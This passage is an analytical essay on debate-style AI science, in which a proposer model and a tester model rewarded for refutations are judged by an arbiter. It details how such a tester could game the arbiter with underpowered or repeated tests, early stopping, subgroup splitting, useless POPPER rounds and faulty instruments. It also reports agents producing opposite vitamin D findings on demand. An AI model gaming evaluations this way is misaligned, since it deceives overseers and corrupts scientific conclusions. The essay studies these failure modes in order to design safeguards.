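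Asking for probabilities might help here too, although Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's proofs don't cover laboratories. If the tester says that each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, checking 30 of them at random should reveal about three faults. If the tester is right and the assumptions are independent, the chance of finding none is only about 4%, so finding none would give the proposer good evidence that the tester was exaggerating. But a tester that says 1% may still have a valid objection, because a hundred independent assumptions that are each 99% reliable have a 63% chance of including at least one false one.

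### From arguments to experiments

Some of the tactics the debate critics learned, such as using bold text and inventing quotations, would be useless in a laboratory. These tactics don't affect how fast bacteria grow, and an arbiter that reads the measurements directly doesn't have to trust the tester's description of them. This is an advantage over debate, where the judge may have little to go on besides the two models' words and its own reasoning.

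But the tester still chooses the experiment. If it uses too few flasks, a true hypothesis can fail even though the measurements are genuine. The mathematics judge could expose a bluff by redoing the algebra, but an arbiter faced with disappointing growth rates may need someone to pay for a larger experiment to find out whether they mean anything. Limiting the length of critiques doesn't help, since a plan for an underpowered test can be short.

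The quibbling over the meaning of "numbers" probably carries over to the meaning of "growth", and training will reinforce it if the arbiter ever gives credit for it.

A laboratory would also find it harder to notice that anything had gone wrong. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. could track the judge's errors because they had the correct answer to every problem. A laboratory would see only that more hypotheses were failing, which could just as well mean that the proposer's ideas had got worse.

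## How can statistics be made to refute a true hypothesis?

A tester can refute a true hypothesis with genuine measurements and correct arithmetic if it can choose how many tests to run, how large to make them, when to stop and how to analyse the results. The effect of most of these choices is easy to calculate.

### Many tests and weak tests

Suppose K slows growth by exactly 20%, so the hypothesis is only just true, and each test has a 5% chance of rejecting it by chance. The tester runs 20 independent tests, and one rejection counts as a refutation. The hypothesis passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the tester refutes a true hypothesis 64% of the time. If it then reports only a test that rejected the hypothesis, the arbiter sees a single well-designed experiment with a 5% error rate.

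Refuting a true hypothesis takes fewer tests if a non-significant result counts as a failure, as it did for the tester with three flasks in each group. Such a result is compatible with no effect but may be equally compatible with a large one. Under this rule, each test's chance of refuting a real effect is one minus its power.

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) gives an example from brain imaging. A group of language-model agents that tests hypotheses about medical scans compared 13 patients whose tumours had a certain genetic change with 86 whose tumours did not. The power to detect a medium-sized difference was 0.38, so a real difference of that size would be non-significant 62% of the time.

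A true effect will fail at least one of three tests 49% of the time, even if each test has the conventional 80% power. The three-flask test of K has a power of about 65% if K slows growth by 25%, so if it is run three times, K will fail at least once 73% of the time.

### Stopping early, splitting the data and adjusting it

A tester can also plan a strong experiment and stop it early. Suppose it plans twelve flasks in each group but checks the results after three, and gives up if the slowing isn't yet significant. If K slows growth by 25%, the full experiment would miss the effect about 1% of the time, but the early check would miss it 35% of the time. Stopping early would also look like a sensible way to save resources on an unpromising compound.

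The tester can also keep adding flasks and retesting until the hypothesis about K fails. If K slows growth by exactly 20% and the tester runs a test at the 5% level after each fifth of the flasks, the hypothesis has about a 13% chance of failing at least once. With unlimited flasks and tests, it would be certain to fail eventually.

Testing subgroups separately works in a similar way. Suppose the twelve pairs of flasks stand on four shelves, three pairs to a shelf. The whole experiment has 99% power to detect a 25% slowing, but each shelf alone has only 65%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one shelf shows no significant slowing. The tester can then announce that K doesn't work on, say, the bottom shelf. The scope rule that excludes a test at 45 °C doesn't exclude this claim, because the bottom shelf also holds broth at 37 °C.

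The choice of analysis can make even a very large effect disappear. One hypothesis given to VERITAS was that brain tumours without a mutation in a gene called IDH have larger regions that light up with contrast dye. In a direct comparison of 495 patients, the difference was so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10²⁷ studies. In four of the five runs that Stoffl and colleagues examined, the agents adjusted for the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, and the difference vanished, so the system rejected the hypothesis.

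The adjustment was a mistake. Tumours without the mutation mostly have the highest grade, and tumours of that grade light up most, so holding grade constant removes much of the effect the hypothesis is about. It is like asking whether K slows growth after adjusting for how often the cells divided. Nobody rewarded these agents for refutations, and adjusting for other variables is standard advice. A tester rewarded for refutations could learn to make reasonable-sounding adjustments until the effect went away.

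### Two agents and one dataset

Fa and Culjak showed how much an analysis can vary while its choices remain defensible. They gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. The agents could choose which people to include, how to weight them, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

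Both agents succeeded. The first found that the questionnaire score, which has a maximum of 27 points, fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no change (p = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The second agent reported its estimate per 1 nmol/L, and converting it to the first agent's units makes them easier to compare:

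| | Change in score per 10 nmol/L | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looking for a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent looking for no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The second agent found an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, and an arbiter that looked only at significance would accept that as a refutation.

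Fa and Culjak instead conclude that agents make it too easy to produce positive findings. An agent writing software can run each version and discard the ones that fail, but repeated attempts to reanalyse a fixed dataset mostly add plausible explanations that only new experiments can rule out. Researchers have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time. An agent can attempt a refutation as easily as it can write a polished analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving it out. Fa and Culjak therefore want every claim that rests on an agent's analysis of existing data to include the best attempt to falsify it. Journals could require a runnable analysis and encourage reviewers to use agents to challenge it.

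This seems a sensible answer to having many false positives, but an agent told to attack the vitamin D finding could do what the second agent did. Fa and Culjak ask for checks that would probably refute a conclusion if it were an artefact. They don't require the checks to be unlikely to refute a true conclusion, which a fair test also needs.

### What does POPPER falsify?

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that falsification-first evaluation is already feasible. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built it to check hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein usually called IL-2. It works in rounds:

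1. A design agent proposes an experiment and states its null hypothesis, for example that the activity of ZAP70 is unrelated to the activity of IL-2 genes. The agent sees the names of the columns in the available datasets but not the data, so it can't pick a test because it already knows the result.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how closely the experiment bears on the main hypothesis. POPPER discards experiments with low scores.
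3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, using the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published results fit κ = ½, which makes the e-value 1/(2√p).
5. POPPER multiplies the e-values from all rounds so far. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, it declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it runs another round, up to a fixed limit.

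With α at 10%, the product has to reach 10. A single experiment would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach that, while two experiments with p-values of 0.01 would together reach 25.

An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The product of successive e-values then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are fair or worse. The chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten, no matter when the gambler stops, so stopping when the result suits doesn't invalidate the test.

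However, the theorem limits only how often POPPER validates a false hypothesis, not how often it fails to validate a true one. POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis, that ZAP70 does *not* regulate IL-2. Rejecting the null validates the hypothesis that ZAP70 does regulate IL-2.

That would matter less if POPPER always described the second outcome as "not validated", as Huang and colleagues define it in their formal account. But they instruct the model that writes the final summary to conclude that the hypothesis is false if the experiments fail to reject the null, even if the model would otherwise conclude that the hypothesis is true.

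Huang and colleagues measured both error rates on a mixed benchmark from six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the data:

| Hypotheses | False ones validated | True ones validated | True ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| Genes and IL-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 40.9% |

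The first column is close to the 10% target, as the theorem predicts, and the last column is about four times as large. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 instead on the IL-2 hypotheses, POPPER validated only 3.1% of the false ones, but it also missed about two thirds of the true ones. The IL-2 set contains just 20 true hypotheses, so the exact figures are uncertain. Someone who compared the two models only by false validations would prefer o1, even though it missed more true hypotheses.

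### Useless tests in the ZAP70 example

Huang and colleagues publish the results for ZAP70 round by round. The e-values below follow from their formula:

| Round | What the experiment looked for | p-value | e-value | Published running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and IL-2 pathway proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Related activity of ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
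| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and the IL-2 pathway | none | none | none |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The first experiment found nothing, and its p-value of 1 halved the evidence. The third produced no p-value, so it should not have changed the total. The final total would then be 2.67 × 23.1, or about 61. The published total is half that, which implies that POPPER treated the missing result as another p-value of 1.

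Huang and colleagues write that the system records a failed experiment and moves on, but in a run for another gene, LCP2, a failure was counted in the running total. The execution agent looked at a shortened printout of gene names, wrongly concluded that the dataset didn't contain the two genes it needed, and reported p = 1 as a default. The running total fell to 0.5. Huang and colleagues see this run as a sign of robustness, because later experiments made up the loss and POPPER still validated LCP2. A run with weaker evidence from its other experiments might not have recovered.

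For ZAP70, the e-values of the two informative experiments multiply to about 123. Four useless experiments beforehand would each halve the total, bringing it to 7.7, below the threshold of 10. POPPER also allowed only five experiments for each of these gene hypotheses, so four useless ones would leave room for just one of the two informative ones. A tester rewarded for refutation could therefore make a true hypothesis fail by using up the rounds on useless experiments, without producing any evidence against it.

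Multiplying by 1 when an experiment can't be carried out would fix part of this. It would preserve the guarantee as long as the failure was unrelated to what the result would have been. It wouldn't help with the first experiment, which ran properly but was a poor test, because a gene can regulate IL-2 through intermediaries without its protein touching the IL-2 pathway proteins in the test. In the LCP2 run, the design agent made this point when criticising its own first proposal. It then proposed a similar experiment in the next round, and the relevance checker scored that experiment 0.8 out of 1.

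The checker protects against false validation. Without it, POPPER validated 34% of the false IL-2 hypotheses instead of 8.2%. POPPER's theorem assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis of every experiment is true. It does not require the converse, that if the main hypothesis is true, the experiment will probably find something. A laboratory needs the converse to refute a hypothesis.

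### A label for weak evidence

VERITAS comes closer to what a laboratory needs, because it distinguishes between evidence against a hypothesis and a lack of evidence. Its agents play a principal investigator, an imaging specialist and a statistician. They plan a study, measure hearts or tumours on the scans and write the statistical code. A fixed rule, whose output the agents never see, then gives the hypothesis one of four labels:

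| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | The result is significant at the 5% level and in the predicted direction |
| REFUTED | The result is not significant and the power is at least 80%, or it is significant in the opposite direction |
| UNDERPOWERED | The result is not significant and the power is below 80% |
| INVALID | The available data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

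The rule calculates power for the smallest effect of interest, which Stoffl and colleagues set for each hypothesis beforehand. Calculating it from the observed effect would be pointless, because nearly every non-significant result would look underpowered.

Stoffl and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 64 hypotheses, five of which the data couldn't test. The agents' majority verdict was right for 81.4% of the other 59 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a smaller companion model, and for 71.2% with smaller open models. The fixed rule's majority label was right for 76.3% and 67.8% with the same two sets of models.

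In individual runs, 12.6% of the REFUTED labels were wrong with the OpenAI models and 24.2% were wrong with the open models. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the higher figure to weaker code, which produced null or invalid results for true hypotheses even though there were enough patients. The power calculation can't detect this problem because it is based on the number of patients and assumes that the analysis works.

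Each of these percentages is the share of refuted hypotheses that were true. A tester that refuted eight hypotheses, one of them true, would score 12.5% whether the set contained two true hypotheses or two hundred. To learn how often a true hypothesis gets refuted, a laboratory has to try the tester on hypotheses it already knows to be true.

The 80% power threshold is also fairly lenient towards the tester. If a study has exactly 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest, and the true effect is exactly that size, the result will be non-significant one time in five, and the rule will label the true hypothesis REFUTED. Larger effects and larger studies make this error less likely, so one in five is the highest rate for effects of at least that size. But a tester rewarded for refutations would aim for that rate by running studies with 80% power, the lowest that still allows a REFUTED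 label.

An agent rewarded for refuting hypotheses would also benefit from setting the threshold for the smallest effect of interest. Stoffl and colleagues recalculated the correct labels for their benchmark with three standard values for this threshold. With the smallest value, 14 hypotheses counted as refuted and 13 as underpowered. With the largest, 23 were refuted and 4 underpowered. The data were the same each time, and the number of supported hypotheses stayed at 32. Someone other than the tester should therefore set the threshold before the experiment.

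VERITAS also includes a critic, which normally takes part only while the agents are measuring scans and running code. When Stoffl and colleagues let it join the planning and interpretation as well, the open models' labels were correct in 53.2% of individual runs, down from 63.4%. Although it was not rewarded for refuting hypotheses, the critic raised spurious doubts about feasibility, which led the principal investigator to declare testable hypotheses untestable. It also pressed for adjusted analyses where a simple comparison would have been enough.

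### Requiring evidence that the effect is too small

A better rule would make the tester show that the effect is smaller than the hypothesis claims. This can be done with an equivalence test, which usually consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an important effect in each direction. If both succeed, the effect lies within a range too small to matter. The hypothesis about K makes a claim in only one direction, so the tester needs only one of the two tests, to show that K slows growth by less than 20%.

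The following figures compare this rule with one that counts every non-significant result as a refutation. They use the same variation between flasks as before and a 5% significance level throughout:

| Flasks per group | K slows growth by 25%: refuted if non-significant | K slows growth by 25%: refuted by the one-sided test | K does nothing: refuted if non-significant | K does nothing: refuted by the one-sided test |
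|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 2% | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 11% | 1% | 95% | 75% |
| 12 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 95% |

If a non-significant result counts as a refutation, a tester rewarded for refuting hypotheses does better with fewer flasks, because it refutes more true hypotheses and still refutes just as many false ones. The one-sided test reverses this incentive. A small experiment can then hardly refute any true hypothesis, and the tester has to add flasks to refute false ones.

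Setting a smallest effect of interest also resolves most of the disagreement about vitamin D. Suppose a change of less than 0.1 points per 10 nmol/L is too small to matter, which seems reasonable on a 27-point scale. Both agents' confidence intervals then lie entirely within that range, so any association is negligible by either analysis. If a change of 0.04 points mattered, the second agent's result would be inconclusive and wouldn't refute the first agent's.

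The same caution applies to claims that two methods perform equally well. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in either error rate between POPPER and nine human experts, and so report that POPPER performed comparably. The experts tested nine true hypotheses and nine false ones, which is far too few to rule out a large difference. The paper mentions the small sample.

Stoffl and colleagues trace VERITAS's labels to work by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, who combined equivalence tests with ordinary significance tests, but VERITAS doesn't run equivalence tests. It can therefore label the hypothesis about K SUPPORTED even if K slows growth by only 10%. The same can happen under any rule that accepts a significant result.

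### Minimum power and an error budget

Even with an equivalence test, the tester can refute a true hypothesis by running many small experiments. If K slows growth by 25%, each three-flask experiment has only a 2% chance of refuting the hypothesis, but there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 such experiments will refute it.

The first is a minimum power. Before admitting a test, the arbiter could require a 95% chance of refuting K if K does nothing. This is stricter than the usual 80%, and it raises the number of flasks needed in each group from seven to thirteen. That difference is trivial for bacteria in broth, but a similar change could double the number of patients in a clinical study, and a laboratory might reasonably accept more inconclusive results instead.

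The second is an error budget for refutations. The laboratory fixes the total chance of ever refuting a true hypothesis, say 5%, and every test uses part of it. The tester could run 20 tests at the 0.25% level, or it could use 2.5% on the first test, 1.25% on the second and so on, halving each time, without exceeding the total. The limit holds even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false refutation can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Each extra look at the data and each separate shelf must also count against the budget, or the tester will get its extra chances there.

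Splitting the budget among more tests makes each one weaker. A twelve-flask experiment refutes a useless K 95% of the time at the 5% level, but only 68% of the time at the 0.25% level. The tester therefore has a reason to run only a few good experiments.

The laboratory could enforce the same budget with e-values by reversing POPPER's method. The null hypothesis would be that K slows growth by *at least* 20%, and the tester would have to collect evidence against it until the product of the e-values reached 20. The chance of refuting a true hypothesis would then be at most 5%, even if the tester could stop whenever it liked. Useless experiments would now tend to reduce the product. With POPPER's conversion formula, a single twelve-flask experiment would be enough about half the time if K did nothing, and the tester could run more if one wasn't enough.

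This works for K because the hypothesis specifies how large the effect must be. "ZAP70 regulates the production of IL-2" doesn't specify a size, so an arbitrarily small effect would make it true, and no experiment can rule out an effect that small. Before a tester can refute such a hypothesis statistically, someone has to decide how much regulation would count.

These calculations also all assume that the instruments work. If a density reader gave the same number for every dense culture, a test would refute K with great confidence whatever K really does, even if the test had plenty of power, a fixed smallest effect and a strict error budget.

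## When a prediction fails, is the hypothesis or the test at fault?

A broken density reader can sink the hypothesis about K because the predicted result doesn't follow from the hypothesis alone. Leaving chance aside, the full argument runs like this:

1. If K slows the growth of B by at least 20% in broth at 37 °C, *and* the reader works, the K is undamaged, the broth is the right one and the incubator holds its temperature, then the flasks with K will show clearly slower growth.
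2. The flasks with K don't show clearly slower growth.
3. So either the hypothesis is false or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is.

A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one auxiliary assumption is false. To conclude that the hypothesis is false, the tester also needs the premise that all the auxiliary assumptions are true, which the failed prediction does not support.

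### Duhem's problem and Quine's

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in the early twentieth century. One of his examples, in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, 1976, a reprint), is an experiment on the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault tested this and found the opposite. Many people thought his result had refuted the particle theory, but Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough could have changed those assumptions and kept the theory.

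Duhem thought the difficulty was worst in physics, because a physicist needs physical theory even to read the instruments. A physiologist can more easily set aside the theory under test and report the facts. But Duhem conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on a body of theory. The same is true of anyone who measures bacteria with a beam of light.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a much wider claim in 1951. He held that experience tests all our beliefs together, so we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others (*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, could keep the belief by deciding that they are on a different street or even that they are hallucinating. Quine didn't think such responses were sensible. He thought people usually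 prefer the change that disturbs their other beliefs least. Philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem-Quine thesis", but *The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) argues that Duhem's thesis is different from Quine's.

A tester rewarded for refutations needs only Duhem's version, because it can get them by exploiting a few ordinary assumptions about plate readers and broth. Quine's version is more useful to a proposer that tries never to give up a hypothesis.

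### Choosing a test that is likely to break

Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard, who complained of scientists "doing experiments only in order to destroy a theory". Bernard thought they observed as badly as people who were too fond of their own theories, because they recorded only what suited them. A tester rewarded for refuting hypotheses can do similar damage even if it records everything accurately, provided it can choose its instruments.

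Suppose 70 of every 100 hypotheses are true, and the tester can use an old reader or a recently checked one. The chance that all the auxiliary assumptions hold is 60% with the old reader and 95% with the checked one. If the hypothesis and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the prediction can't fail. Otherwise it fails half the time. The tester earns a point for each failed prediction.

| Per 100 hypotheses | Old reader | Checked reader |
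|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that fail | 15 | 15 |
| True hypotheses that fail | 14 | 1.75 |
| Tester's points | 29 | 16.75 |

The old reader earns the tester 73% more points, and every extra point comes from a true hypothesis.

### How much blame should the hypothesis take?

The table also illustrates the Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem, which is to divide the blame between the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions according to probability. Before the test, a hypothesis had a 0.7 chance of being true. With the old reader, 14 of the 29 failures involve true hypotheses, so a failure lowers that chance to 0.48. It also lowers the chance that the auxiliaries hold from 0.6 to 0.31. With the checked reader, a failure lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true to 0.10, and the chance that the auxiliaries hold only from 0.95 to 0.85.

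If the hypothesis starts with probability h and the auxiliaries independently have probability a, the hypothesis ends up with probability

h(1 − a) / (1 − ha).

Michael Strevens defended this formula in 2001. The formula treats a failed prediction as showing only that the hypothesis and the auxiliaries aren't all true. The "half the time" in the example cancels out because it is the same whether the hypothesis, the auxiliaries or both are false. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks.

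Their objection makes a difference to K. In both of the following cases, the starting probabilities are still 0.7 for the hypothesis and 0.6 for the old reader working. Suppose first that a false hypothesis always fails, whatever the reader's condition, while a bad reader hides a real effect half the time. A failure with the old reader then lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 0.32 instead of 0.48. Suppose next that a false hypothesis leads to this particular failure only one time in fifty with a working reader, and that a bad reader produces it half the time whether the hypothesis is true or false. The probability of the hypothesis then stays at 0.69.

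The second of these variations resembles a case from astronomy that Jon Dorling analysed in 1979. The Moon seemed to be gradually speeding up, and Laplace appeared to have explained this with Newton's theory. John Couch Adams later found an oversight in Laplace's mathematics, so observations that had supported the theory now conflicted with it. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

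Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He estimated that only about 2% of the belief astronomers placed in rival theories went to theories that would explain the speeding-up without tidal friction or something like it. On these figures, the conflict lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.897 and that of the auxiliary assumption to 0.003.

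Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that the assumption lost more probability than Newton's theory mainly because the theory's rivals couldn't explain the Moon either. The assumption's lower starting probability was only a minor reason. Even if the assumption starts at 0.99, it drops to 0.165, while Newton's theory drops to 0.75. Dorling thinks theories rarely have this protection in the social sciences, where a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result is usually easy to find. For example, most rivals to Marx's theory had no trouble explaining why workers' living standards rose under capitalism.

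K is in the same position as Marx's theory here, because the obvious rival hypothesis, that K does little or nothing, predicts the failure very well. A proposer therefore can't excuse a failed test of K by pointing out that astronomers were right to stand by Newton.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls this kind of analysis a homework problem. Given an episode in which scientists blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, a Bayesian can find probabilities that would justify that choice. But someone who swapped the theory's probabilities with the auxiliary's would blame the theory, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to start with.

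Dorling's results partly answer this, since swapping only the starting probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary doesn't change which of them takes most of the blame. The verdict reverses only if one also swaps the figures for how well the alternatives explain the result. The dispute is therefore mostly about the 2%, and Mayo writes that she has no idea how to assign such odds.

Mayo thinks scientists settle such questions by testing the auxiliaries separately. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a watch. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other possible cause of the symptoms. Similarly, researchers can find out whether the density reader works without having any opinion about K.

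Her objection is particularly strong when rewards are involved. A tester that earns points for refutations would say that its auxiliaries have a probability of 0.99, and a proposer that earns points for survival would say 0.5. Each would then use Bayes' theorem to reach the verdict that earns it points. But the two approaches can be combined: a separate test of the reader gives the arbiter a probability that neither party made up, and the arbiter can use the formula to calculate how much a failure should count.

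### Neptune, Vulcan and a loose cable

In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction assumed that the seven known planets were the only ones, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier questioned that assumption rather than the theory. Each calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had placed it.

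Mercury's orbit also didn't match Newton's predictions, and astronomers responded as they had with Uranus, by proposing another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the strategy succeeded for Uranus even though Newton's theory was false.

Nobody could have told the two cases apart by logic, and a rule that always blamed the theory or always blamed the auxiliary assumption would have got one of them wrong. Duhem thought scientists would eventually settle such questions by "good sense", but sensible people could have believed in Vulcan. Astronomers told the cases apart by further observation. Each excuse implied that there was a planet in a particular region of the sky, so they could look for it.

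In the third case, the equipment was at fault. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. If correct, the result would have been strong evidence against relativity. The effect was far too large to be a statistical fluctuation.

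One worry was that the physicists had misjudged when the neutrinos left CERN, because each pulse of the beam was long. They repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses and got almost the same answer, which ruled out that error. But the timing signal still passed through the same optical cable. Early in 2012, the team found that the cable was badly connected, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive earlier than they did. A second fault, in a clock, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

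A separate test confirmed the diagnosis. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, so physicists could compare the times the two recorded. OPERA's times had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. This comparison didn't involve neutrinos from CERN, and its result didn't depend on whether relativity was true.

The repeat measurement shows why failures that share an auxiliary shouldn't count separately. If K fails twice with the same old reader, and the reader is either sound both times or faulty both times, then under the formula's assumptions the hypothesis's probability stays at 0.48 after the second failure. If the second failure came from a different reader, equally doubtful but independent, the probability would fall to 0.27. A tester that wants an impressive series of refutations can get one by reusing the same faulty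 reader.

### Were the replications faithful?

In experiments on people, researchers can find it hard even to agree on what the auxiliary assumptions are. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in 2016 that many of the repeats had not been faithful to the originals. For example, the replicators had used Italian participants to repeat a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans. Gilbert's team also noted that the replicators had asked the original researchers beforehand whether they approved of the plans. By one measure, about 60% of the repeats with approved plans succeeded, compared with about 15% of the others.

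That looks like good evidence that the tests were at fault, but researchers who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to approve a plan, in which case the findings without approval were weaker to begin with. The Open Science Collaboration replied that Gilbert and his colleagues were inferring causation from a correlation, and that neither optimism nor pessimism about psychology was yet justified.

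*Many Labs 5*, published in 2020 by Charles Ebersole and a large group of colleagues, tested the disputed auxiliary assumption directly. The team took ten of the studies whose original researchers had raised concerns about the replication, revised the plans with expert review, and ran both the criticised and revised versions in several laboratories. If poor fidelity had caused the failures, the revised versions should have found larger effects. The effects were hardly larger, with a median correlation of 0.05 under the revised plans and 0.04 under the criticised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

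Unfaithful plans were probably not the main reason for the failures in those ten studies. This doesn't settle the matter for the rest of the 100, and experts can revise a plan and still miss whatever made the original work. But testing the revised plans was far more informative than further argument about the use of Italian participants.

### Controls and stakes

The easiest separate test is often a positive control, a sample that should show the effect if the experiment is working. For K, the tester could add some flasks containing an antibiotic that reliably slows B by about 25%. If B also appears to grow at full speed in those flasks, something is wrong with the experiment, and the arbiter should void the test.

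The size of the positive control's effect matters. An antibiotic that killed nearly all the bacteria would leave the broth clear, which even a reader that can't distinguish one dense culture from another would detect. The control would pass, but the test of K would still be worthless. A tester that must include a positive control but can choose which one has a reason to choose an antibiotic that strong.

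Suppose the 25% control passes 95% of the time when the auxiliaries hold and 10% of the time when they don't. With the old reader, a passed control raises the probability of the auxiliaries from 0.6 to 0.93. If K then fails, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.13, compared with 0.48 without the control. So a good control also helps an honest tester by making its refutations more convincing. However, 39% of the experiments fail the control and need repeating.

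Positive controls could also catch faulty analysis code like that in VERITAS. Before accepting a null result, an arbiter could add an artificial effect to a copy of the data, making it the smallest size that would matter, and run the same code on that copy. If the code misses the artificial effect, its original null result is very little evidence that no real effect exists.

A positive control checks only the assumptions that it shares with the main test. If K broke down in storage while the antibiotic stayed fresh, the control would pass and K would still fail unfairly. To detect this, someone would have to measure how much intact K was left in the flasks. An arbiter can't ask for a separate check of every assumption, because no test would finish. It therefore needs a way to give the tester an incentive to consider which ones are doubtful.

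One way to discourage unfair tests is to make the tester list its auxiliary assumptions before the experiment and penalize it if any are false. Suppose someone other than the tester inspects a random share of the failed tests, finds every false assumption in them, and cancels the point for each refutation that relied on one. In the example with the two readers, the checked reader becomes the better choice for the tester once more than 70% of failures are inspected. If the tester also loses another point for each false assumption found, inspecting 35% is enough.

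These figures depend on inspectors finding every fault, but OPERA's cable went unnoticed for years. They also depend on the tester being unable to leave the doubtful assumption off its list. The fine should therefore apply to any auxiliary assumption that turns out to be false, whether or not the tester listed it.

### A proposer that always blames the test

A proposer can abuse Duhem's argument as easily as a tester can. When K fails, the proposer suggests that it broke down in storage. When fresh K also fails, the proposer blames the broth, and then the strain of bacteria. Each excuse might be true, but the proposer can always find another.

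Mayo's answer is that whoever proposes the excuse must produce evidence for it. The laboratory could store some K for the same length of time under the same conditions and measure how much remains. If nearly all of it does, storage can't explain the failure. If K has lost some of its strength, the loss must still be large enough to account for the missing effect. Defenders of Newton faced the same demand after the eclipse of 1919. Many accepted that starlight had bent near the sun and looked for a cause other than Einstein's gravity, but any cause they proposed had to be capable of bending the light by the observed amount.

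Mayo also warns against searching the data for an excuse when a prediction fails. She imagines a researcher who expects a chemical to cause lung cancer, finds no extra cases, and then notices that the exposed people took more vitamins. Perhaps the vitamins protected them, but in a large dataset the researcher was very likely to find some such difference even if the chemical was harmless. An automated proposer can search thousands of these differences in minutes, so it should have to choose one explanation and test it on new data.

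A proposer can still blame a new auxiliary assumption each time the last one proves sound. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, judged such defences by whether they led to successful new predictions, as the one for Uranus did. An arbiter can also discourage excuses, as it does for the tester, by penalising the proposer for the extra experiment whenever the assumption it blamed turns out to be sound.

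## How many failed tests should sink a hypothesis?

Suppose the density reader works, K is fresh, the broth is the right one, and K still fails a test. A one-strike rule rejects the hypothesis immediately. A several-strike rule records the failure as an anomaly, a failed prediction that doesn't yet count as a refutation, and rejects the hypothesis only after several anomalies.

Popper required more than a single failed test before accepting a refutation. Rejecting a hypothesis after one failure is easy to program, though, and it sounds like his account of the 1919 eclipse.

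### What Popper asked for

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his main book on scientific method, Popper writes that a few stray observations will hardly lead scientists to reject a theory. They should count it as falsified only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it. The claim that this effect exists, which he calls a falsifying hypothesis, must itself be testable and have passed some tests. A disappointing result from one set of flasks therefore wouldn't refute the hypothesis about K. Someone would have to claim that K slows B by less than 20% in broth at 37 °C, and that claim would have to pass tests by others.

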